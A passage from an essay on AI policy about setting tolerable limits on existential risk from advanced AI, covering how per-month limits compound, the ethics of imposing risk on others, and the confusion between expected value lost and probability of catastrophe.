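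One participant rejected the whole question, arguing that accepting any such risk means accepting killing people in expectation. Even a 0.01% chance of extinction amounts to roughly a million expected deaths. The author replied that billions of people might die over the coming decades without advanced AI, which could also prevent other disasters. Comparing death tolls doesn't address the participant's full objection, which was partly to anyone imposing the risk on others without their agreement.

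Regulators would need to define their limits much more precisely. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule limiting each company to less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that limit for 18 months would create a total risk of about 16%, even though the limit sounds as strict as the poll's median. For three companies doing so independently, the total would be about 42%. The assessors enforcing the rule would also have to decide whether "existential" covers a takeover that leaves everyone alive.

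Some people in the AI industry want to be able to slow development without setting a limit yet. In July 2026, staff at leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

A tolerance chosen for one reading can be absurd on the other. If a government took the poll's 1% as a limit on the expected fraction of future value lost, it would have to forbid AI that was certain to leave everyone alive and flourishing but led to a future with only 98% of the best feasible value. On Priya's scale, never building AI would also exceed the limit, since a humanity confined to Earth loses almost all future value, so the government might have no option that meets it.

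Mistaking an expected loss for a probability of catastrophe is more dangerous than the reverse. Someone might reasonably accept an expected loss of 92% because waiting would not reduce it. A regulator who took that figure as an acceptable probability of catastrophe could approve a system with a 92% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom's 97% could be misused similarly. It is a chance of extinction, and he notes that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, because such an AI might not kill everyone. Priya could still count a takeover by that AI as a near-total loss.

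A limit on the expected loss makes sense only relative to the alternatives. In the ten-year example, building now loses 2.2 more percentage points of the future's value than waiting, so a rule that allowed at most one extra point would require the delay. A limit on the probability of catastrophe is easier to use without comparing alternatives, but it may be impossible to meet. If people set it at 10% and the risk stopped falling at 15%, they would have to break their own rule or never build advanced AI.
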